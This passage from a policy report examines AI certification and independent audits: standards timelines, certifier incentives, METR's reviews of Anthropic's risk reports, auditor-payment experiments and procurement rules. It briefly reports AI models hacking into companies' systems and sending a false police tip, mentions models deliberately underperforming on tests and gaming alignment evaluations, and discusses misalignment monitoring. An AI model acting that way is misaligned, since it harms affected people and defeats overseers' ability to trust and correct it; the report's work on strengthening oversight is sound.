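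That may still leave companies little time. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards may not arrive until April 2027, and that the Commission is drafting guidelines in case they are late. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to legal effect. If the others arrive in April and take as long, companies will have under five months to apply them before the December deadline.

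None of this covers frontier developers' models. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models. It points developers to the voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### How many companies have certificates

Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of AI certificates. In April 2026, BSI said only a small number of organisations were certified to ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide totals for 16 management standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for information security, but has no figure for ISO/IEC 42001.

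Even the large totals are uncertain. The count for ISO 9001 apparently rose by 76% in one year, from 837,978. A change in who supplied data is a more likely explanation than 600,000 new certificates. The survey draws on IAF CertSearch, a global database that not every certifier has to use. Germany's accreditor, DAkkS, tells certifiers in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it won't object if they stay out, and warns that putting their data there voluntarily may break accreditation law.

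### Why companies keep renewing

ISO first published ISO 9001 in 1987, and companies still pay for its certificates although quality management is rarely in the news. This is good evidence that certification can sustain spending without public attention. Once a customer has written a certificate into a contract, a supplier that lets it lapse may lose the contract, so its managers have a reason to keep paying even if they don't care about the standard.

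Insurers can create the same pressure, as AIUC does by requiring AIUC-1 certification. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers, which insure insurers, should encourage insurers to recognise certain standards and perhaps require them as a minimum for cover. They also want governments to recognise private standards that work, and industry bodies to set up accreditation for AI auditors. AIUC would benefit if others adopted its standard, but the insurers behind its policies stand to lose more than most standards bodies if the standard is too easy to meet.

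Unlike a good insurance premium, a pass-or-fail certificate doesn't reward companies for improving beyond the passing mark. Suppose an agent must mishandle fewer than 1% of test requests to pass. A retailer whose agent mishandles 1.2% has a strong reason to improve it, but a retailer whose agent mishandles 0.8% gets nothing for reducing that to 0.1%. If buyers look only at the certificate, companies will tend to spend enough to pass and then stop. Awarding several grades and publishing the test results would both help.

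### Paper compliance, lenient certifiers and old standards

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse held a European certificate while it sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system and visited regularly, but the company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products unless they had evidence that something was wrong. The EU has since added unannounced audits to its rules for medical devices.

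An AI company could deceive a certifier more easily. The retailer could show auditors an agent that sends every large refund to a human, then remove that step after they leave to save money. This would leave no physical evidence like a factory or barrels of silicone. Surprise tests on the live agent would be much better at catching this than a scheduled visit, and they would be cheap because the tester could pose as a customer.

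Companies can also look for a certifier that will pass them. In 2012 reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* made up an artificial hip with dangerous design flaws and asked European certifiers to approve it, and at least one was ready to. The accreditation rules try to prevent this by making certifiers examine what might bias them. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS* (2026), which India's accreditor, NABCB, uses for AI certifiers, lists finances, contracts and commissions for bringing in new clients as possible sources of bias. But it leaves out how easily an unhappy client can leave. Accreditors also depend on fees from the certifiers they oversee.

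Some certifiers avoid this oversight. The International Accreditation Forum warned that companies can pay for audits that lack it, sometimes without knowing, and that the resulting certificates look like all the others (IAF, 2024). The market for AI certificates is already "becoming crowded", according to BSI, so buyers will have more certifiers to check.

The last problem is that certificates go out of date. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, the figure Trout and colleagues give, it could grow about 500-fold over the life of a three-year certificate. A management standard holds up fairly well, because an instruction to assess new risks still applies as agents improve, but a list of tests becomes outdated much faster. AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter, which is sensible, but a buyer then has to know which edition an agent passed.

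### What certificates achieved in other industries

The quality management standard ISO 9001 is old enough for economists to have studied what happens after companies adopt it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched adopters in California with similar companies that hadn't adopted it, using a sample of nearly 1,000. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. Adopters were also far more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster.

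A certificate may help a company win customers, but the survival result seems almost too large for that to be the whole explanation. Companies that expect to grow are also more likely to apply for a certificate, and matching can remove only the differences that researchers can observe. The small effect on injuries is less surprising, because ISO 9001 covers product consistency rather than workplace safety.

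A standard that deals with safety directly seems to do better. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, an occupational safety standard, in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*. American workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, and afterwards they had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than the study estimated they would have had without it. This is encouraging for AI, although factory managers know much better than AI developers which accidents they are trying to prevent.

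ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is the closest match to ISO/IEC 42001 because it regulates procedures and sets no limit on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined over 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the rest, even after adjustment for past emissions, past violations and the facilities' reasons for joining. So a management standard can improve results without prescribing them. However, the facilities reported their own emissions, and they also faced government inspectors and legal limits, which AI companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate often do not.

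When a certificate is easy to get, websites that have it can be less trustworthy than those that don't. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with more than 500,000 others. He used data from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as harmful downloads and spam. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

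The seal could have produced this result just by attracting less trustworthy sites, without making any site worse. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a well-known one does, and TRUSTe did little to keep dubious sites out. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which was stricter, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company settled. An AI certificate issued without careful checks could attract less trustworthy companies in the same way, and buyers who relied on it would then be worse off than those who ignored it.

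### Labels on consumer devices

Since 2020, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has tried to avoid the problems of a single pass mark by labelling devices such as cameras and smart locks at one of four levels. For the two lower levels, the maker declares that it followed secure design practices and that the device meets requirements such as having no universal default password. At the third level, a laboratory checks the software for known flaws, and at the fourth it also tries to break into the device. Makers pay for the laboratory work. Wi-Fi routers must have a label to be sold in Singapore, but the scheme is voluntary for most other devices.

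Labels can influence what people choose. In *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay* (2020), Shane Johnson, John Blythe and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary devices with different prices, features and labels. Participants preferred devices with a label, except when the label implied weak security. For two of the label designs, they would pay as much for security as for premium features. Their written answers suggested that they didn't treat a label as a guarantee.

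People in such experiments don't spend their own money, and the labels tested weren't Singapore's. No published study appears to have tested whether shoppers there know that the lower levels rely on the manufacturer's own declaration, or whether devices with higher levels suffer fewer attacks. A company buying an AI agent has more time to check what a label covers than someone buying a doorbell, but it also has far more to understand.

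### Whether certified AI fails less often

There appears to be no published study of whether certified AI systems or companies have fewer failures than others, and the best-known cases don't settle the question. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and in 2026 it disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems and sent a false tip to the police. The disclosures could be read as evidence that the certificate is worthless, or equally that the management system is working, since the standard requires a company to find, record and correct its mistakes. Neither reading is well supported without data on how often similar models fail at companies that lack a certificate.

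Incident counts would be misleading here too, since certified companies may look harder for incidents. Insurance claims per million tasks would be a better measure. AIUC may eventually have enough claims to compare certified agents with each other, but not with uncertified agents, which it doesn't insure.

A government could run a randomized trial to test whether certification makes AI agents safer. If 200 small companies with customer service agents applied for help with the cost of certification, officials could choose 100 of them by lottery. A year later, testers posing as customers, including some posing as fraudsters, would send every agent the same few thousand requests. A lower failure rate among the companies that received help would be good evidence that certification had made their agents safer. The trial would provide little evidence about catastrophes, but its evidence about everyday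 failures would be stronger than the evidence gathered for ISO 9001 in almost forty years.

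## Independent audits and who pays the auditor

A certifier checks a company against a published standard, but hardly any standards cover the worst risks from frontier models. An auditor of a frontier developer therefore has to start from the company's claims, check whether the evidence supports them, and look for anything the company has left out. This takes skilled people and access to trade secrets. The developer usually decides who gets that access and often pays the auditor as well.

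### What an auditor examines

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse of models, unintended harm from models, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The auditor would examine the models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how managers make decisions about safety. The auditor would include hardware because records of computing power can reveal a large model that the company never mentioned.

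They want auditors to look at the whole company because a finding that is true of one system can be misleading about the rest. Anthropic, for example, has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. An auditor who tested only the public product during those months could have found the filters working. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 risk report.

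At a minimum, auditors need to be able to send a model many test requests. For more confidence, they also need incident reports, meeting notes, staff interviews, and versions of the model without safeguards, which show what could happen if the safeguards failed. A developer can protect its secrets by having auditors work in its offices or on monitored laptops. If it refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

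They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What an outsider can conclude | What the audit can't rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | The auditor found no glaring problem in that system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
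| 2. Moderate | Months; logs, safety documents, interviews and partial access to the models' workings | The company ran its tests as described and followed its rules where the auditor looked | Problems elsewhere; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has no major hidden training runs and cuts few corners | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
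| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it wants to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

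Loose cost estimates suggest that money isn't the main obstacle. For a developer just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold, a $5 million annual audit would take about 1% of revenue. It is harder to find qualified auditors and ensure that they lose nothing by reporting bad news.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews of a developer. Its October 2026 review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

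Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

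That last finding is a good argument for giving outsiders confidential material, since a careful reader of the public report would have been too reassured. But the review covered only one document and included no tests of the models, so it would fall short of level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It also couldn't rule out that the internal report was incomplete. The review's main reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

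Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Anthropic then gave a METR team much deeper access, which it announced as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

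The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to reveal that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

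METR saw more in November than in October, but the public could check less of its reasoning. A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned about this kind of problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that talk of auditing may be premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can clearly verify. Even a good score on an alignment test is hard to interpret, because training may have taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra is right that these problems limit what an audit can prove about catastrophic risk, but they matter less when checking simpler facts, such as whether a filter was on.

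Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law and a bank can't remove them.

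METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, by taking part in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR is funded mainly by donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Gyges's point about authority still holds, however, because METR needs access to do its work, and a developer can withdraw access as easily as it could withdraw a fee.

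### What an honest audit costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor makes $300,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the client for four more years. If a harsh but honest report has a 50% chance of ending the relationship, it would cost the auditor an average of $600,000. If the auditor softens the report, there might be a 5% chance of being found out and losing $5 million in fines and lost clients, for an average cost of $250,000. An auditor that cared only about money would therefore soften the report.

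If someone other than the audited company chose the auditor, the auditor would no longer risk losing the $600,000 by writing a harsh report. If inspectors also repeated a fifth of all audits and could recognise when a report had been softened, the average cost to the auditor of softening a report would rise to at least $1 million.

The Indian state of Gujarat tested both changes together. Factories there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample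 of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. The plants they audited then cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

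This is unusually strong evidence that the way an auditor is hired and paid affects what it reports. It can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. The plants also had good reason to fear an accurate report, since the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

Some of this would carry over to AI. A second team could repeat a sample of a developer's tests on the same version of a model, or check that the developer's logs are complete. An engineer can recheck a reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney, but the team would have no such direct check on a judgement that catastrophic risk is low. Two teams could still assess the same evidence independently, and readers would learn something if the teams disagreed.

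Random assignment is harder with only a handful of developers and perhaps fewer qualified auditors, because auditors would soon be assigned the same clients again. Even so, a developer could no longer choose to avoid a particular auditor. Central payment wouldn't solve METR's problem, because METR risks losing access, and an auditor needs a legal right of access to prevent that.

Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor at level 3 and above. At lower levels they rely on weaker protections, such as disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Given the results from Gujarat, waiting until level 3 to require payment by someone other than the developer seems too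 late, because level 1 and 2 audits are the ones companies can buy now.

### How the United States reformed financial audits

The United States instead left companies to pay their financial auditors but added a body to inspect the auditors' work. Before 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after concealing huge debts in accounts that Andersen had approved.

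Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. The board can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. Fees on public companies and brokers fund the board.

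In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied the effect of inspecting auditors, using the fact that inspections started at different times for different auditors. After a company's auditor became subject to inspection, the company's share price reacted more strongly to unexpected profits, which suggests that investors trusted its figures more. This is evidence about trust rather than accuracy, though an auditor is of little use to investors unless they trust it.

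The inspectors still find serious gaps in the evidence behind many audits, including 46% of those they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem, because inspectors pick riskier audits and a gap in the evidence doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after some of its senior staff used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect. The leaks came from board employees, some of whom had moved to KPMG. This is a good argument for keeping rechecks secret and for waiting periods before inspectors can join the firms they inspect.

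Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. As a quicker step, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good existing audits are. That wouldn't need a new law, and even a small fund could pay to repeat some past evaluations.

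### Finding and training auditors

Stricter oversight can drive auditors out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing public companies after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that on average they had done worse work than those who stayed. Financial auditing had enough other auditors to absorb the loss, but frontier AI has few.

The best evidence on what AI auditors need to know comes from *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), for which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed 15 professionals and experts. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each, and about who should license auditors. Some feared that standards would narrow auditors' work to the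 items on a checklist.

Groves and colleagues recommend that auditor qualifications have separate tracks. For example, an auditor of the retailer's refund agent would study payment fraud and consumer law, while an auditor of a frontier developer would need to know how a model can deliberately underperform in a test. Separate tracks make sense because few people could master both. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect a lead auditor to hire specialists in fields such as biology and security.

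The interviewees identified regulation and market pressure as major sources of demand for auditors, though fifteen interviews can't show how many auditors there are or how many the world needs. People are unlikely to spend years training for work that no client has to buy, especially when AI developers would hire many of them for more money. If a law required audits starting a few years after it passed, training courses would have time to grow.

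Groves and colleagues also call an auditor *second-party* if it has a contract with the company it examines, and *third-party* if it has no such contract. Most of the industry ignores this distinction. Most paid AI audits are second-party, including those that companies advertise as independent.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires annual bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although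 other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 that had published an audit and 13 that had posted the notice. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Employers also have a reason not to publish. An audit showing that a tool selects one group at 75% of the rate of another could help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

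The city did little to find out who was complying. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department.

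A law on frontier developers should avoid some of these problems, because there are few such developers and a threshold based on computing power is less open to interpretation than the word "substantially". But officials would still have to notice when an audit was missing or empty, and the fine would have to exceed the cost of an honest audit.

### What the law asks of frontier developers

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Its successor, SB 53, only requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators and to disclose how far evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Illinois requires independent audits, but that requirement has not yet taken effect.

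Congress could override these laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would regulate frontier AI federally, and in autumn 2026 a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing. A federal law that broad could cancel the Illinois duty before anyone had carried out an audit under it, so the federal audit rules would matter a great deal.

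The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is looser. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that pledge by having an outside evaluator test a single model, without anyone examining the company as a whole.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. The voluntary code of practice asks for independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The shortage of auditors can therefore legally excuse a company from using one. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

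The EU has a much firmer rule for the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, they must pay for an independent audit every year, the fee can't depend on the result, and the same auditor can't stay for more than ten years in a row. The platforms still choose their auditors, so the rule is much weaker than the Gujarat scheme, but lawmakers could copy it for frontier AI.

Mandates also differ in what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks a company only against its own safety framework can be no stricter than the framework. According to Mowshowitz, the campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defended the omission as necessary for flexibility. That may be a fair reason when the science is changing fast, but the omission leaves an auditor with little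 to enforce. A mandate should therefore also require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

### Legal protection for verified companies

Some lawmakers would rather attract companies to audits than force them, which is the idea behind Connecticut's pilot of licensed verifiers and the Ohio bill to shield the owners of verified systems from liability. (Brundage and colleagues also propose safe harbours, but theirs would protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, without leaving victims unable to claim.)

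Supporters reasonably argue that a valuable legal benefit could make companies pay for checks that no legislature has managed to require, and that private verifiers could update their tests faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. They add that judges and juries would get an expert's view of whether a company had been careful. Opponents reply that companies would stop caring about anything the verifier doesn't check, and that some victims would be left without compensation.

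A hypothetical example shows when each side is right. A developer has a 4% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss and would be liable for 20% of it. A $1.5 million fix would cut that chance by one percentage point. A strict verifier charges $1 million and requires controls that cost $5 million and halve the chance of a loss. A lenient verifier charges the same and requires no controls. Approval from either verifier cuts the developer's share of any loss to 5%.

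| The developer's cheapest plan | Spending | Expected liability | Total cost | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier: make the cheap fix | $1.5 million | $6 million | $7.5 million | 3% |
| Strict verifier: add the required controls | $6 million | $1 million | $7 million | 2% |
| Lenient verifier: change nothing | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | 4% |

Legal protection makes the public safer if the verifier is strict, even though the developer no longer makes the cheap fix, but it makes the public less safe than no protection if the verifier is lenient. A developer that can choose its verifier will save $4 million by picking the lenient one, which is why Gabriel Weil's comparison with credit rating agencies is worrying.

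Licensing verifiers would help only if the state was willing to revoke their licences. A better design, borrowed from Gujarat, would have the state assign the verifier, pay it from a common pool and have a second team repeat some of its checks. Until a state does that, courts should remain free to give a lenient verifier's findings little weight, as they can in Connecticut.

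## Customers, investors and public procurement

A company will pay for an audit, even with no law requiring it and no legal protection in return, if its customers won't buy unaudited products. Governments, investors and businesses that build on AI models could all demand audits, but so far most ask for little evidence of safety.

### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

The online retailer doesn't make the model behind its refund agent, so its safety depends partly on another company's spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models this relationship mathematically, with one AI provider and several competing firms that use its model. Events happen in this order:

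1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers.

In the main version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or regulatory penalties. The provider still has a reason to invest, because it can charge more for a safer model.

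A firm keeps adding training examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. The number it adds is

*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ), where *k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here *k*ₘ is the total amount of safety training that the firm wants, and *n* is the number of examples the provider has used. The provider's examples are less relevant to the firm's work, so they count only as *n*^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. Each of the firm's own examples costs λ. Accidents raise the firm's cost per sale by *b* when it has almost no safety training, and *A* is the profit it loses for each unit of extra cost. β sets how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

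Suppose β is ½, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the cost of accidents. If *bA* is $2 million and each example costs $8, the retailer wants 125,000^(2/3), or 2,500, examples. The examples cost $20,000, and the remaining accidents cost the retailer $40,000.

Suppose the provider trains on 160,000 examples of its own and ρ is also ½. These count as 400, so the retailer buys only 2,100 and saves $3,200. Ten such retailers save $32,000 in total, while the provider spends $8,000 at five cents an example.

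But the provider recovers only part of that saving through its fees. If it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, it stops at 160,000 training examples, although 640,000 would maximize its joint profit with the retailers. The retailers would gain by paying for the extra training together, but each negotiates alone. In this case the provider's underinvestment wastes money without making the agents less safe, because the retailers make up the difference.

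Competition between the retailers pushes their spending up. A retailer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains much less. If ten retailers sell moderately similar goods (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), each wants 2,500 examples, although about 990 would maximise their joint profit.

More competitors don't always bring more safety, though. With twenty retailers in the same market, each would sell less and have less to gain from lower costs, so each would want only about 1,750 examples. We also can't infer much from the result about a race between frontier developers, since the main model has only one provider.

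### Audits, fines and subsidies

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety and audit firms against it, fine them for accidents, or subsidise their training. The formula lets us compare these for the same retailer, leaving out the provider's contribution. Each policy below raises the retailer's training from 2,500 examples to about 3,970:

| Policy | Retailer's training cost | Its accident costs, including fines | Its total cost | Subsidy |
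|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Audited minimum of 3,970 examples | $31,700 | $31,700 | $63,500 | $0 |
| Fines that double the cost of accidents | $31,700 | $63,500 | $95,200 | $0 |
| Subsidy for half the cost of training | $15,900 | $31,700 | $47,600 | $15,900 |

The paper reaches the same general conclusion. Audits and fines increase safety without a subsidy, but they reduce profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly. Very strict rules could also drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, but someone has to fund them. A minimum requirement has no effect if the retailer already meets it.

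The audited minimum looks cheap here partly because the model assumes perfect enforcement at a fixed cost to the regulator. It also assumes that firms are identical and that AI doesn't let one drive out the rest. The model covers everyday errors that shrink predictably with more training, but not catastrophes.

The number *b* matters most for funding assurance because it represents everything that makes an accident expensive for the firm. When nobody traces harm to strangers back to the firm, *b* is close to zero, and more competition wouldn't raise it.

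### How much assurance British companies buy

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the British technology ministry, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain and employed 12,572 people. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that used AI and had built up assurance work in-house.

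The ministry's widely quoted figure of £1.01 billion is an estimate of value added (roughly what firms sell minus what they buy from other firms), not measured revenue. The specialists contributed about £360 million of it.

There is some sign of growth, since an earlier government study had found only 17 specialists in 2023. The figures for 2035 are forecasts:

| Figure | Amount | What it rests on |
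|---|---|---|
| Value added, 2024 | £1.01 billion | Economic estimate |
| Forecast for 2035, made in 2024 | £6.53 billion | Growth continues at about its rate of the previous five years |
| Forecast for 2035, made in 2025 | £18.8 billion | Britain removes barriers to widespread use of AI |

The first forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the second about 30%. The forecast nearly tripled in ten months, though both versions start from the same estimate for 2024. The higher forecast is better read as a statement of the UK government's hopes.

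DSIT blamed weak demand for AI assurance mainly on a lack of understanding. Only 44% of the 1,347 business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments, but just 35% were familiar with red teaming. Most buyers wanted assurance to protect their reputation. Consumers worried about only a few kinds of risk, so companies couldn't learn from their purchases which of the other risks mattered.

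Buyers also have reason to doubt the quality of AI governance tools. The study cites the World Privacy Forum, which found that 38% of the tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures.

Ignorance is probably part of the explanation, but the study's own findings suggest that rules matter too. Demand was strongest in sectors such as finance and pharmaceuticals, where checks were already routine, and British buyers seeking assurance increasingly cited the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring algorithms. An online guide to assurance, one of the ministry's main remedies, can't create the pressure that rules do.

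The government promised a roadmap for independent assurance by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. The roadmap's main institution, a consortium to create an AI assurance profession, followed in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurers need, and work out what information they need from clients. Professional certification would come later.

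The £11 million innovation fund was due to open for applications in spring 2026. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated on 28 July, lists it as active but names no recipients. The roadmap has so far produced an organisation and a plan of work, but it has had little visible effect on what companies buy.

techUK, which represents technology companies and helps to run the consortium, is more optimistic. It reports that investors are asking for assurance evidence, that insurers are considering it, and that purchasing teams are starting to put AI governance into contracts. It may well be right about the direction, but it has an interest in a growing market and gives no figures for how many buyers do this.

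### What governments ask of AI suppliers

A government can require evidence from every supplier at once. Several governments have started to do this, though the evidence often comes from the supplier or from the department that wants to use the system.

| Buyer | What it asks for | Who produces or checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, under rules of April 2025 | Tests before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring for "high-impact" AI | Mainly the agency, with information from the supplier |
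| US federal agencies buying language models, under rules of December 2025 | A policy on acceptable use, documents describing the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs | The supplier |
| Canadian federal departments, since 2019 | An impact assessment for automated decisions, and the right to test proprietary software | The department, with expert peer review of riskier systems |
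| EU public bodies | Model contract terms on risk management, documents and audits | Depends on the contract, since the terms are voluntary |
| British government | A self-assessment of how the supplier manages AI, which ministers planned in 2024 to build into purchasing | The supplier |

The American rule on high-impact AI covers uses such as decisions about benefits or medical care. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The separate rule for language models comes from an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". It deals with truthfulness and political neutrality, so a model could comply and still be easy to trick into sending money to a fraudster.

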